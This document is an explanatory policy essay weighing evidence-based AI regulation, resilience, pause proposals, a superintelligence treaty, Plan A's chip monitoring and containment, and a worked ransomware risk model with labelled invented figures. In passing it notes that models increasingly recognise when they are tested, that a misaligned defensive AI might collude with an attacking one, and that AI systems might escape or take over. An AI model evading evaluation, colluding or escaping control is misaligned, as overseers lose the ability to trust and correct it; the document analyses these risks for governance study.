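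Encryption is a favourable example for Kapoor and Narayanan, because the feared harm was limited and the benefits were enormous. They acknowledge that Americans have accepted new government powers in other cases, such as wider FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. Still, their three objections are good reasons to demand strong evidence before restricting AI. The objections apply much less to studying AI, since a company can report an accident without withdrawing its product.

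### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their reply on this difference. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because governments come to understand the risk through those rules.

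They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, so they may find a model's openly offensive remarks but miss subtler prejudice. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had completed nine successful launches before it was destroyed on its tenth.

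Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues found that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's defence in 1965, when a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence".

A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also limited. By 1965 the industry was denying strong scientific evidence that smoking caused cancer. The evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is much less direct, so a person can ask for more of it in good faith.

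Casper and colleagues propose 15 practical measures that would produce information without presuming which risks are real, and their proposal doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Developers would register their most advanced models, report serious incidents, document how they could shut a system down, and let independent experts assess the risks. Governments would set up expert institutes and protect whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place, while the United Kingdom and the United States had one each.

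Courts could also compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Lawyers now advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because an opponent could use those records in a lawsuit. If every developer had to keep such records, staying silent would no longer protect a company, and careful work would help it in court.

Casper and colleagues argue that reporting rules would impose only a modest burden, since leading developers had already promised to do the most demanding parts. They reply to people who fear the rules would lead to heavier regulation that this would happen only if policymakers found the reported information persuasive.

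The evidence needed to require outside assessments depends on how a government writes the rule. Publishing an assessment after release takes a company some staff time, but an assessment that it must pass before release works like a licence and needs stronger justification. The requirement works best as a way to gather evidence for later decisions.

### Resilience when experts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of this. They too recommend "evidence-seeking policies", including transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. More broadly, they propose that governments make society resilient enough to absorb harm and recover, whatever AI turns out to do.

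"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread slowly through important work, as electricity did through factories, because organisations need time to change and will test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. The paper therefore calls catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers and users never intended, a "speculative" risk. This means that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but research could help settle it. The paper's example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements removed the uncertainty. The example also supports studying speculative risks promptly, since the astronomers learned the answer only because they kept measuring.

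Narayanan and Kapoor think experts will go on disagreeing about AI. They also think policymakers can't just compromise between the opposing views, because measures against a superintelligence tend to concentrate control of AI in a few hands, while measures against ordinary misuse and abuse of power tend to spread it. They therefore favour policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved wrong. They also think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

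Three groups of policies pass this test, and they call these "no regret" policies:

- strengthening institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- preparing people and governments to respond, through research funding, technical expertise in government, transparency and international cooperation
- building early warning systems and defences against known dangers, and helping defenders to adopt AI

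A fourth group of policies would help if AI behaves like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligence harder to control. It includes open model releases and competition among both developers and regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is hard with open-weight models because their release is irreversible. By the standard Narayanan and Kapoor apply to restrictions, such a release should also require strong evidence.

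Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Many organisations know how to build capable models, and costs keep falling. Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a terrorist needs only a model good enough for a particular attack, and such a model gets cheaper every year. It is as if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect everyone.

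Their 2026 essay on government intervention gives more detail on resilience. Governments would fund AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and pay experts who report flaws. They would also improve screening of orders for synthetic biological material and track access to dangerous substances to protect against biological attacks. These defences would work whether or not an attacker used AI.

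Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a restriction needs more justification if it targets harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, limits people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. A licence requirement passed by a legislature would meet the first two conditions and an emergency order banning a model could meet all three, but they don't rule out either.

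In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation for people who take seriously both AI's power and the obstacles to its effects. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore see making a model's goals safe as only one defence among many, and they call resilience the most neglected. They also want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI.

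### Preparing for risks that are not yet immediate

In 2025, the AI Futures Project replied to *AI as Normal Technology* with six objections, one of them to the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had given nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, but forecasters also disagree about how likely it is. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed by a factor of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to address the risk that AI might erode social trust, though no one has a precise model of how that would happen.

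The AI Futures Project thinks that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if "speculative risk" were a meaningful category. In early March 2020, some observers thought COVID-19 would become a global disaster if cases kept growing at the same rate. Others expected it to come to nothing, as most alarms do. The group argues that people should have acted on their best estimate, since certainty might come too late.

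This shows that a government can't treat an unknown probability as zero. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations, which include much preparation. The AI Futures Project concedes that the two never explicitly told policymakers to disregard speculative risks, and calls them "maybe 75% allies".

Narayanan and Kapoor differ more from the AI Futures Project over the distant future. They see no need to imagine what follows the slow spread of AI, because people living through that spread will be better placed to prepare for what comes next. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, people could usefully have thought about an industrial world but not about computers. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years of its reply, but argues that preparation would be worthwhile even if the crisis were 50 or 100 years away. It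 points to climate change, antibiotic resistance, the US federal debt and unaffordable housing, all problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled. Distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, but preparing for them still has some value.

In each of those cases, though, people knew decades ago what would help. Doctors could have prescribed fewer antibiotics, and cities could have built more houses. Nobody has comparable knowledge about how to control a superintelligence. The examples make a good case for early study and for building broadly useful capacity, but a weaker one for restricting AI 50 years before a crisis. The case for restriction is much stronger if the crisis may be only a few years away, as the AI Futures Project believes.

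The group also doubts that resilience would work against a superintelligence, the danger it fears most. It compares ordinary security measures to a good password, which stops a common criminal but not a national intelligence agency. Defensive AI wouldn't help either if it were also misaligned, because it might make a deal with the attacking system. If the group is right, a government could carry out every no-regret policy and still be exposed to a superintelligence.

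### Which premises the events of 2026 bear on

Of the theory's premises, slow adoption has held up least well. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and named the adoption rate as a key measure to watch. By December 2026, *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), described AI as rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, with adoption growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. This doesn't refute the whole theory, because an electricity company can use AI widely without letting it make the most dangerous decisions. But it weakens the expectation that caution will slow adoption enough for regulators to keep up.

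Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to screen out badly behaved systems by trying them on less critical work first. This depends on a system behaving the same way after it gains more responsibility. Models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a trial is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Their doubts about nonproliferation have held up better. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones so soon that restricting closed models alone gains only months. That also leaves little time to strengthen hospitals and power grids, which is a reason to start that work before a dangerous ability appears.

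The evidence on self-improvement is harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues report that, in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. But AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments long before it can write an acceptable paper by itself, so this test may give a late warning. The two sides still disagree about restrictions, but both now want to measure self-improvement. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor saw little use in looking so far ahead.

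Resilience is also hard to put into practice. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little to build it, because the work requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. When they wrote in 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. They present resilience as a less burdensome alternative to restricting AI companies, but it can't serve as one until governments fund and implement it.

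## Whether those who warn of AI risk have offered workable proposals

Kapoor and Narayanan's programme for resilience still needs a government to pay for it. Sceptics think the people who warn of catastrophe don't even have a proposal to offer a government.

### Who says there is no plan

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) made an early version of this charge in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, though his argument was closer to saying that nothing would work than that nobody had proposed anything. He argued that nobody can predict what a radical technology will do, just as nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw the effects of printing, and he recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI catastrophe. He also saw no way to stop AI development, because governments that couldn't make the United Nations work or end the war in Ukraine would not cooperate on AI. If the United States waited, he argued,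 it might get a Chinese version of the technology. Cowen still supported research on aligning AI with people's intentions, and had funded some of it.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner asked Cowen for his own proposals and offered two. He wanted an urgent, billion-dollar research effort on alignment, modelled on the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines, and he wanted AI companies to let outside auditors test powerful models before release. He recalled that in March 2020 the German health minister said COVID-19 was nothing to worry about, then within about two days said nobody could do anything about it. But Aschenbrenner partly agreed with the sceptics, and called the proposals for a pause "pretty naive so far".

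In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who want to slow AI down assume extra time will lead to wiser decisions but can't explain how. He makes an exception only for Yudkowsky, who wants to wait until scientists can enhance human intelligence. Landau-Taylor thinks American institutions are getting less competent, so a delay of five or ten years might leave a worse government in charge when superintelligence arrives. He also expects that a government convinced of AI's importance would develop it for the military. A commenter on the piece doubts that such a varied group of people could ever have a single plan.

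Some people who worry about AI have made the charge too. In 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, was concerned that nobody had published a detailed plan for what to do if AI replaced top researchers within about two years. In November 2026, Patel gave part of Kokotajlo and Erdil's conversation the title "There is no plan, because people are in denial". Kokotajlo's group had published a long and detailed plan that July. The complaint therefore makes more sense as one about what governments and companies have adopted than about what anyone has written.

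### Six tests of a workable proposal

An engineer who reports that a bridge's cables are corroding doesn't need to know how to replace them, and whether she is right doesn't depend on what she suggests doing about it. But if she asks the city to close the bridge, the council can reasonably ask how long the closure will last, how people will get to work, and why it would make anyone safer.

The same is true of AI. A bad remedy doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and someone can be right about the danger without having any remedy. People who want governments or companies to bear a large cost do need a remedy, and it is workable if it passes six tests:

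1. It names who has to act.
2. It defines the action clearly enough for people to tell whether anyone has taken it.
3. It gives a date or a trigger.
4. It identifies the money, staff and equipment needed.
5. It includes a way to check that everyone is complying.
6. It gives a reason to think that the risk would fall.

The first four come from the definition of a plan. The fifth matters because AI companies and rival states have strong reasons to cheat. The sixth is necessary because a government could carry out a detailed plan perfectly without making people safer.

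A proposal can pass all of the tests even if no one is likely to adopt it. A tax reform, for example, can be workable and still lose every vote. Kokotajlo made this distinction when he told Axios for *First look* (2026), "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen.

### Proposals for AI companies

In 2025 Google DeepMind published its technical approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches skilled people at most mental tasks. The approach deals mainly with misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, the company would test its models for dangerous abilities, protect their weights from theft, limit who can use the riskiest abilities and monitor use.

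The plan for preventing misalignment is first to train models to behave well, using other AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to assess alone. Developers would then restrict what a model can do and watch for harmful behaviour, in case the training had failed.

Nobody knows when dangerous AI systems will arrive, so Google DeepMind wanted an approach it could use at any time. The company aims to have the best available safeguards ready and replace them as research improves. It therefore concentrates on methods that work with the way developers train models today. This is a sensible way to plan before the answers are known, but it is mainly a research agenda. Some of the safeguards don't yet exist in a form that would work on much more capable models, and the approach doesn't commit the company to a budget or to stopping if the research fails.

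Christiano's much simpler proposal is to pause algorithmic progress until companies can protect their weights and research secrets. He told Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and that the risk of AI taking over in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

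He argues that good security has to come first because it keeps the option of stopping later. A company might build an extremely capable system, see signs that it is dangerous and decide to wait. If its security is weak, China could steal the system or the methods behind it. The company would then be in a race that it could lose by waiting.

It is hard to decide when the pause should end. Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, thinks it is probably impossible at the moment to secure an AI company against a determined national adversary, which is the kind of thief Christiano has in mind. Requiring companies to meet that standard could make the pause last for years, but if they can restart after meeting a lower one, China might still be able to steal their models. The proposal needs to specify a level of security and have somebody independent confirm that a company has reached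 it.

Outsiders would also struggle to check that a company had stopped. Training a large model takes an enormous data centre, but researchers can test a new algorithm in small experiments that are easier to hide. OpenAI chose to pause some of its own work in 2026, but its competitors might not all do the same.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The two most detailed proposals are for governments. The stricter one comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would stop anyone from building a superintelligence, possibly for decades. They argue that developers are not on track to control one, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

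The United States and China would lead the agreement, because they have most of the frontier developers and enough influence to bring in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The treaty limits the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would rule out new models on that scale. People could still use existing models.

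Inspectors can enforce these limits because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, electricity consumption and tips from whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

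Better algorithms would gradually defeat this system. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission. The treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so inspectors could interview many of them.

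Countries that break the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and eventually action to disrupt their projects. The restrictions could end once governments have strong controls on misuse and alignment researchers have spent years showing that their methods work.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty, people would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse their new powers. They also say the political will for the treaty does not exist, and suggest beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries.

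### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow AI development rather than stop it. In *AI 2040*, the group's year-by-year story of the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040; without the plan, it would have arrived in 2030. The group intends the story as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Kokotajlo explained the proposal's four principles to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments should buy time by preventing sudden leaps in automated AI research. AI companies should publish how they train their models. Many companies and countries should have access to advanced AI, so that no small group controls it. And if the deal collapses, everyone should be able to return to roughly where they started.

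In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the plan, describes how the deal would work. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would then track down the existing chips, and the planners expect them to find 98.5%. They would move the chips into data centres that both countries can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

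Both countries would then let their companies train more capable models at the same controlled pace. They would pause when AI systems reach the level of the best human experts, in the mid-2030s. Developers would keep these systems in secure data centres, with people and other AI systems watching them, and use them to study alignment. The plan relies on the developers' ability to contain the systems, so it doesn't assume that the systems are trustworthy. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue.

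This answers Landau-Taylor's question about what the extra time is for. Researchers would spend it working with AI systems capable enough to help but not to escape. The plan does not answer his doubts about government. Alexander acknowledges that in the story America "makes only good choices", and *Additional research for Plan A* lists American domestic governance among the gaps.

The planners have three main reasons for not going more slowly. Arms treaties tend to collapse, as New START between the United States and Russia did. China might be hiding some of the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, and could use them to build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a small laboratory might eventually be able to build one too.

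Plan A would require companies to publish their methods so that outsiders can judge whether they are safe, while the MIRI treaty would try to prevent dangerous methods from being discovered. A critic replying to the AI Futures Project warned that publication could help someone find an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the plan's authors answered that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but was open to stricter rules if governments supported them and could limit the damage.

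Kokotajlo supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse, though he doesn't claim it is safe or likely. Its authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. As a first step, he would have the United States regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same. One possible rule would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research.

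### Measures that do not depend on one forecast

Todd thinks people should instead look for measures that would help, or at least do little harm, whoever is right about AI. His list of 11 priorities includes faster alignment research, independent testing of models, better security at AI companies and a way to switch off chips if an AI system escapes. The list overlaps with the resilience policies that Kapoor and Narayanan favour, but also includes preparing for an international slowdown.

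Some of these measures are nearly ready to carry out. To protect against engineered pandemics, for example, health agencies could regularly sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for anything multiplying quickly. They could also stockpile protective equipment for essential workers. Both are clear actions with a clear reason to expect less harm, and a government could estimate their cost in the usual way.

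Other proposals are only goals. Todd wants people to "wake up the world" and to prepare for questions such as how to treat digital minds, but nobody could tell when they had finished. He describes his list as a set of priorities, and its eleventh item is to improve the list, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not being a complete plan.

The table compares the five proposals.

| Test | Google DeepMind | Christiano | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project | Todd |
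|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The company itself | AI companies | The US and China, then other states | The US and China, then other states | Varies by measure |
| What they do | Apply safeguards, some still under research | Pause work on algorithms | Ban large training runs and some research | Track chips, publish research and slow automated AI research | Precise for some measures, vague for others |
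| When | As dangerous abilities emerge | Now, until security is good enough | Once states agree, until alignment methods have a long record | A deal around 2029, with superintelligence around 2040 | Mostly before AI research speeds up |
| Resources | No committed budget | Unspecified | Intelligence agencies, police and inspectors | A cost estimate for monitoring hardware | More staff and money |
| Checks on compliance | Mainly internal | Unspecified | Chip tracking, inspections and interviews | Chip tracking and shared inspections | Varies by measure |
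| Why risk would fall | Two layers of defence | Companies could still stop later | Nobody builds a superintelligence yet | Years of alignment research with AI help | Each measure addresses a known weakness |

*The entries for Christiano follow Patel's summary.*

### Whether a pause now would come too early

Erdil opposes a pause at this stage. Kokotajlo worries most about a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that, without any extra chips, ten years of progress takes about six months. Erdil thinks this is unlikely in the next three years. Patel gave another reason to wait when introducing the discussion: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On this view, voters would feel the burdens of a pause before they had seen the danger, and might soon demand that the pause end.

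Aschenbrenner made a similar case in 2023 against a proposed six-month pause. He thought companies would use the time to prepare larger training runs, so the pause would delay them by much less than six months. He also worried that a false alarm would make people less willing to listen later. The United States has a limited lead over its rivals, and if it uses up that lead by pausing too soon, it won't have one when the danger is greater. Aschenbrenner accepted that a pause might be right in a later crisis.

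Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when that moment will come. They also think it is much easier to prevent a dangerous model than to control one that exists. Governments need to watch only the large training runs before such a model is trained, but afterwards they also have to watch everyone who might be running a copy. Each year of delay puts more chips in more places and gives governments more time to build secret data centres. Christiano adds that slowing down would be costly and painful once AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

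These replies make a good case for preparing a pause now. Even Erdil's estimate of a 10–20% chance of such an upheaval within three years is high enough to justify working out who would stop, how inspectors would check and what would have to happen before work resumed. The case for stopping immediately is weaker, because much of the benefit depends on what people do with the time. Todd thinks a single extra year would be worth most when AI becomes able to speed up its own development.

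According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They asked for the ability to slow this research down, a smaller request than an immediate halt.

But preparing for a pause helps only if somebody notices when to pause. Christiano doubts that companies are good enough at assessing risk to see that things are going wrong. Governments would need to agree on the warning signs in advance, and the signs would have to appear early enough to leave time to act.

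Some people think Plan A stops too late. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who called the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen but doubted that it would work as written. Soares expects people using AI systems to study alignment to reach wrong answers and proceed. He would prefer a complete shutdown, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to choose one. The AI Futures Project called a shutdown a serious proposal but recommended Plan A because it thought a shutdown would win less support and be harder to sustain.

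### Whether enforcement would require mass surveillance

Max Hodak, who founded the brain-implant company Science Corporation, objects that a ban on training AI would need pervasive surveillance. Alexander rejects this objection to Plan A in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He argues that inspectors would not need to search people's homes, because most AI chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant can produce. MIRI's proposed treaty would also let someone own $400,000 worth of H100 chips without moving them to a monitored site.

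But Hodak's objection gets stronger with time. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a job that takes 16 H100s today will fit on a single one within three years. Scher and colleagues agree that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and say that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. The treaty's ban on research is supposed to keep computers from reaching that point, but it means watching scientists instead of computers, a drawback the proposal has to acknowledge.

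Plan A creates another privacy problem because inspectors would also monitor how people use AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that the plan's authors expect almost the whole economy to run on AI. A government with access to the data centres could therefore read nearly everything that matters. The plan guarantees that some services won't store customers' data, but only for computing power equal to 100,000 H100s worldwide. It allows the equivalent of up to 100 billion H100s without that guarantee.

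One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with far more private use and without its ban on new advanced open-weight models, which means the planners could fix much of the problem. The author also argued that surveillance would probably be worse if a few companies or governments raced ahead in secret. But the author accepted that the two governments might later remove the privacy protections, and the plan has no mechanism to stop them.

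### Whether rivals would comply

Cowen's doubts about international cooperation apply to both treaty proposals. Alexander thinks China would have good reasons to sign. Its leaders may share the fear of losing control, and a deal that holds both countries to the same pace would suit China, which is behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China's motive may be weaker than this. China trails the United States by perhaps eight months in AI but leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and much else, so its leaders may not believe that they are about to lose. One of Plan A's authors conceded the point, but noted that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

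Kokotajlo points out that hostile countries have cooperated closely before. During the Second World War, American and Soviet officials stayed in constant contact about supplies and military operations, even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the atomic bomb project. He also thinks each country has more reason to restrain its own AI than its own nuclear weapons, because an AI might turn on its owner and a missile is very unlikely to. This argument will persuade only leaders who already believe AI poses that danger.

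Signing an agreement is easier than keeping countries in it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a country has broken an agreement, but can't give that country a reason to stay as leaders and technology change. The two sides would also have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and the rules for settling disputes.

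Plan A says little about those disputes. In its story, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI systems that learn on the job, and American regulators want to ban the method. The two presidents threaten each other and bargain until China agrees to a ban, provided the United States adopts it too. According to the critique, countries are unlikely to give each other that much power over their economies without a better procedure. One of the plan's authors replied that the planners had debated adding more structure and would welcome suggestions, but that even this arrangement would improve on the present.

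Tom Davidson raises the most serious technical objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back software while the world continues to build chips. There would be about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the runaway improvement would therefore be about 25 times faster than in 2030. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

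The planners try to prevent this by letting each country destroy the other's computing power. American data centres would be in places such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in places such as Canada. If either country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres and expect to lose its own in return.

Davidson thinks Plan A's deterrent may fail. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear powers from attacking, but under Plan A it would discourage a country from punishing a cheat. The exchange would also leave China worse off than the United States. China's computing power would fall from about half the American total to about a tenth, because the United States would have more chips in storage. Davidson still considers Plan A's basic logic sound, but he suggests limiting the number of chips and letting software improve slowly instead.

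Aschenbrenner's rule about arms control helps explain why an AI treaty is so difficult. The agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a few secret ones would have made little difference. A small hidden AI project could matter much more, especially if algorithms are improving quickly. The MIRI treaty is meant to make cheating harder by restricting research, and Davidson's version by restricting chips. Neither includes a proven method for making a powerful country comply.

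### How far the charge holds

Whether the charge is fair depends on the kind of proposal.

The criticism that those who warn of AI risk have offered no workable proposals is mostly wrong about technical work. Google DeepMind has described what it would build and how the parts fit together. Sceptics can reasonably object that some of the parts don't exist yet, but they are then objecting to missing answers, not to the lack of a proposal. The approach needs a budget and a commitment to stop if the research doesn't succeed.

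Christiano's proposed pause is easy to understand and could start quickly, but it is incomplete. Someone would have to set the security standard, check that companies had stopped, and get their competitors to join. These are ordinary regulatory problems, and people could work on them without first solving alignment.

Supporters of an international slowdown have made detailed proposals. Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project have specified who would act, what they would do and how inspectors would check. Hobbhahn, who had wanted more detailed plans in 2025, at first thought Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that this was because the problem is so hard, and that Plan A is the best plan available. But neither proposal is ready for governments to carry out, because some of the monitoring technology is missing and nobody has shown how to settle disputes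 or punish a superpower.

Other critics reject the proposals because they don't believe in the danger. Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right about the risk, Plan A would be a serious mistake even if every part of it worked. Better inspections won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how likely the harm is.

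The charge that those who warn of AI risk lack workable proposals is fairest against broad goals such as waking up the world, which no one could be said to have carried out. It applies least to the modest measures on the same list, such as testing wastewater, which a health agency could start without a treaty or any agreement about superintelligence.

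## Identifying risks and estimating their size

Even modest measures compete for money and staff. A government choosing between testing wastewater and protecting hospital computers needs to know what could go wrong in each case, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Finding this out is the first component of a risk-management plan.

### Hazards, routes to harm and risk estimates

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a high-voltage cable, a dangerous germ or an AI model's ability to find flaws in software. A route to harm is the chain of events that leads from the hazard to somebody's loss. For example, a criminal might use the model to find a flaw in a hospital's computers, break in, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. A risk estimate quantifies that chain of events.

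Hazards are easy to mistake for risks because developers can test a model's abilities much more easily than they can measure harm in the outside world. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, treats a model's abilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. The same attack might disrupt a hospital with good backups for an afternoon and a hospital without them for a month.

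### How developers list risks

Older industries have systematic methods for identifying dangers. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Marta Ziosi and colleagues review how well these methods suit AI. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a system piece by piece and applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each piece. If the system is an AI agent that pays a company's invoices, "more" might prompt the team to ask what happens when the agent pays a bill twice. In fishbone analysis, the team instead starts with a bad outcome, such as a leaked customer database, and draws its possible causes as the bones of a fish.

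These methods work best on systems with clear limits. People use the same AI model to write poems, design proteins and manage accounts, so no team can check every use. Published lists of AI risks can help, but a long list may look complete when it isn't. Many databases of past incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or the worst ones.

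Stelling and colleagues found that companies' published frameworks typically cover two to four kinds of danger. The four are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which includes AI that automates AI research. Only Google DeepMind covered all four. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, for example that it must be plausible, severe and measurable, but they don't explain why the risks they leave out fail to meet them. Most companies give no reasons. One of the few explanations given is that research on certain dangers is still immature, which is a poor reason because it excludes the dangers people understand least.

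Frameworks also focus more on what a model can do than on what people allow it to do. An AI system that can only read a company's email is less dangerous than the same system with permission to send email and move money. Ziosi and colleagues found that many developers examine a model's abilities more systematically than its permissions or the setting in which people use it.

### A worked example: ransomware

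Suppose an insurer wants to know how much AI adds to the losses from ransomware attacks on small firms in one country. It can use a simple risk model:

**yearly loss = criminal groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success**

| Factor | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 100–200 |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 80 | 50–100 |
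| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 2–6% |
| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | $200,000–$400,000 |
| Yearly loss | $20 million | $90 million | $20 million–$480 million |

*All figures are invented.*

Without AI, the groups make 5,000 attempts a year, 100 succeed, and the victims lose $20 million. With AI, the groups make 12,000 attempts, 360 succeed, and the victims lose $90 million. No factor rises by more than 60%, but together the increases multiply the loss by 4.5.

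The insurer can't be sure of the figures with AI, so it gives each one a range. At the bottom of every range, AI makes no difference, and at the top, the loss is 24 times as large as it would be without AI.

The insurer can find out which assumption matters most by varying one factor at a time across its range while holding the others at their best guesses. Varying the chance of success changes the total by $120 million, from $60 million to $180 million. No other factor changes it by more than $72 million. The insurer would therefore learn most from better evidence about success rates. It could pay for an uplift study, in which some people attack a test network with AI's help and others without it.

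The factors are unlikely to all be at the top of their ranges unless something connects them. Suppose each factor has a 1 in 4 chance of being at the bottom of its range, the same chance of being at the top, and otherwise equals the best guess. If the factors are independent, the chance of a $480 million loss is 1 in 256, and the average loss is about $112 million. But an AI system that is good at breaking into networks is probably also good at automating attempts. If all four factors rise and fall together, the chance of a $480 million loss is 1 in 4, and the average loss is $170 million.

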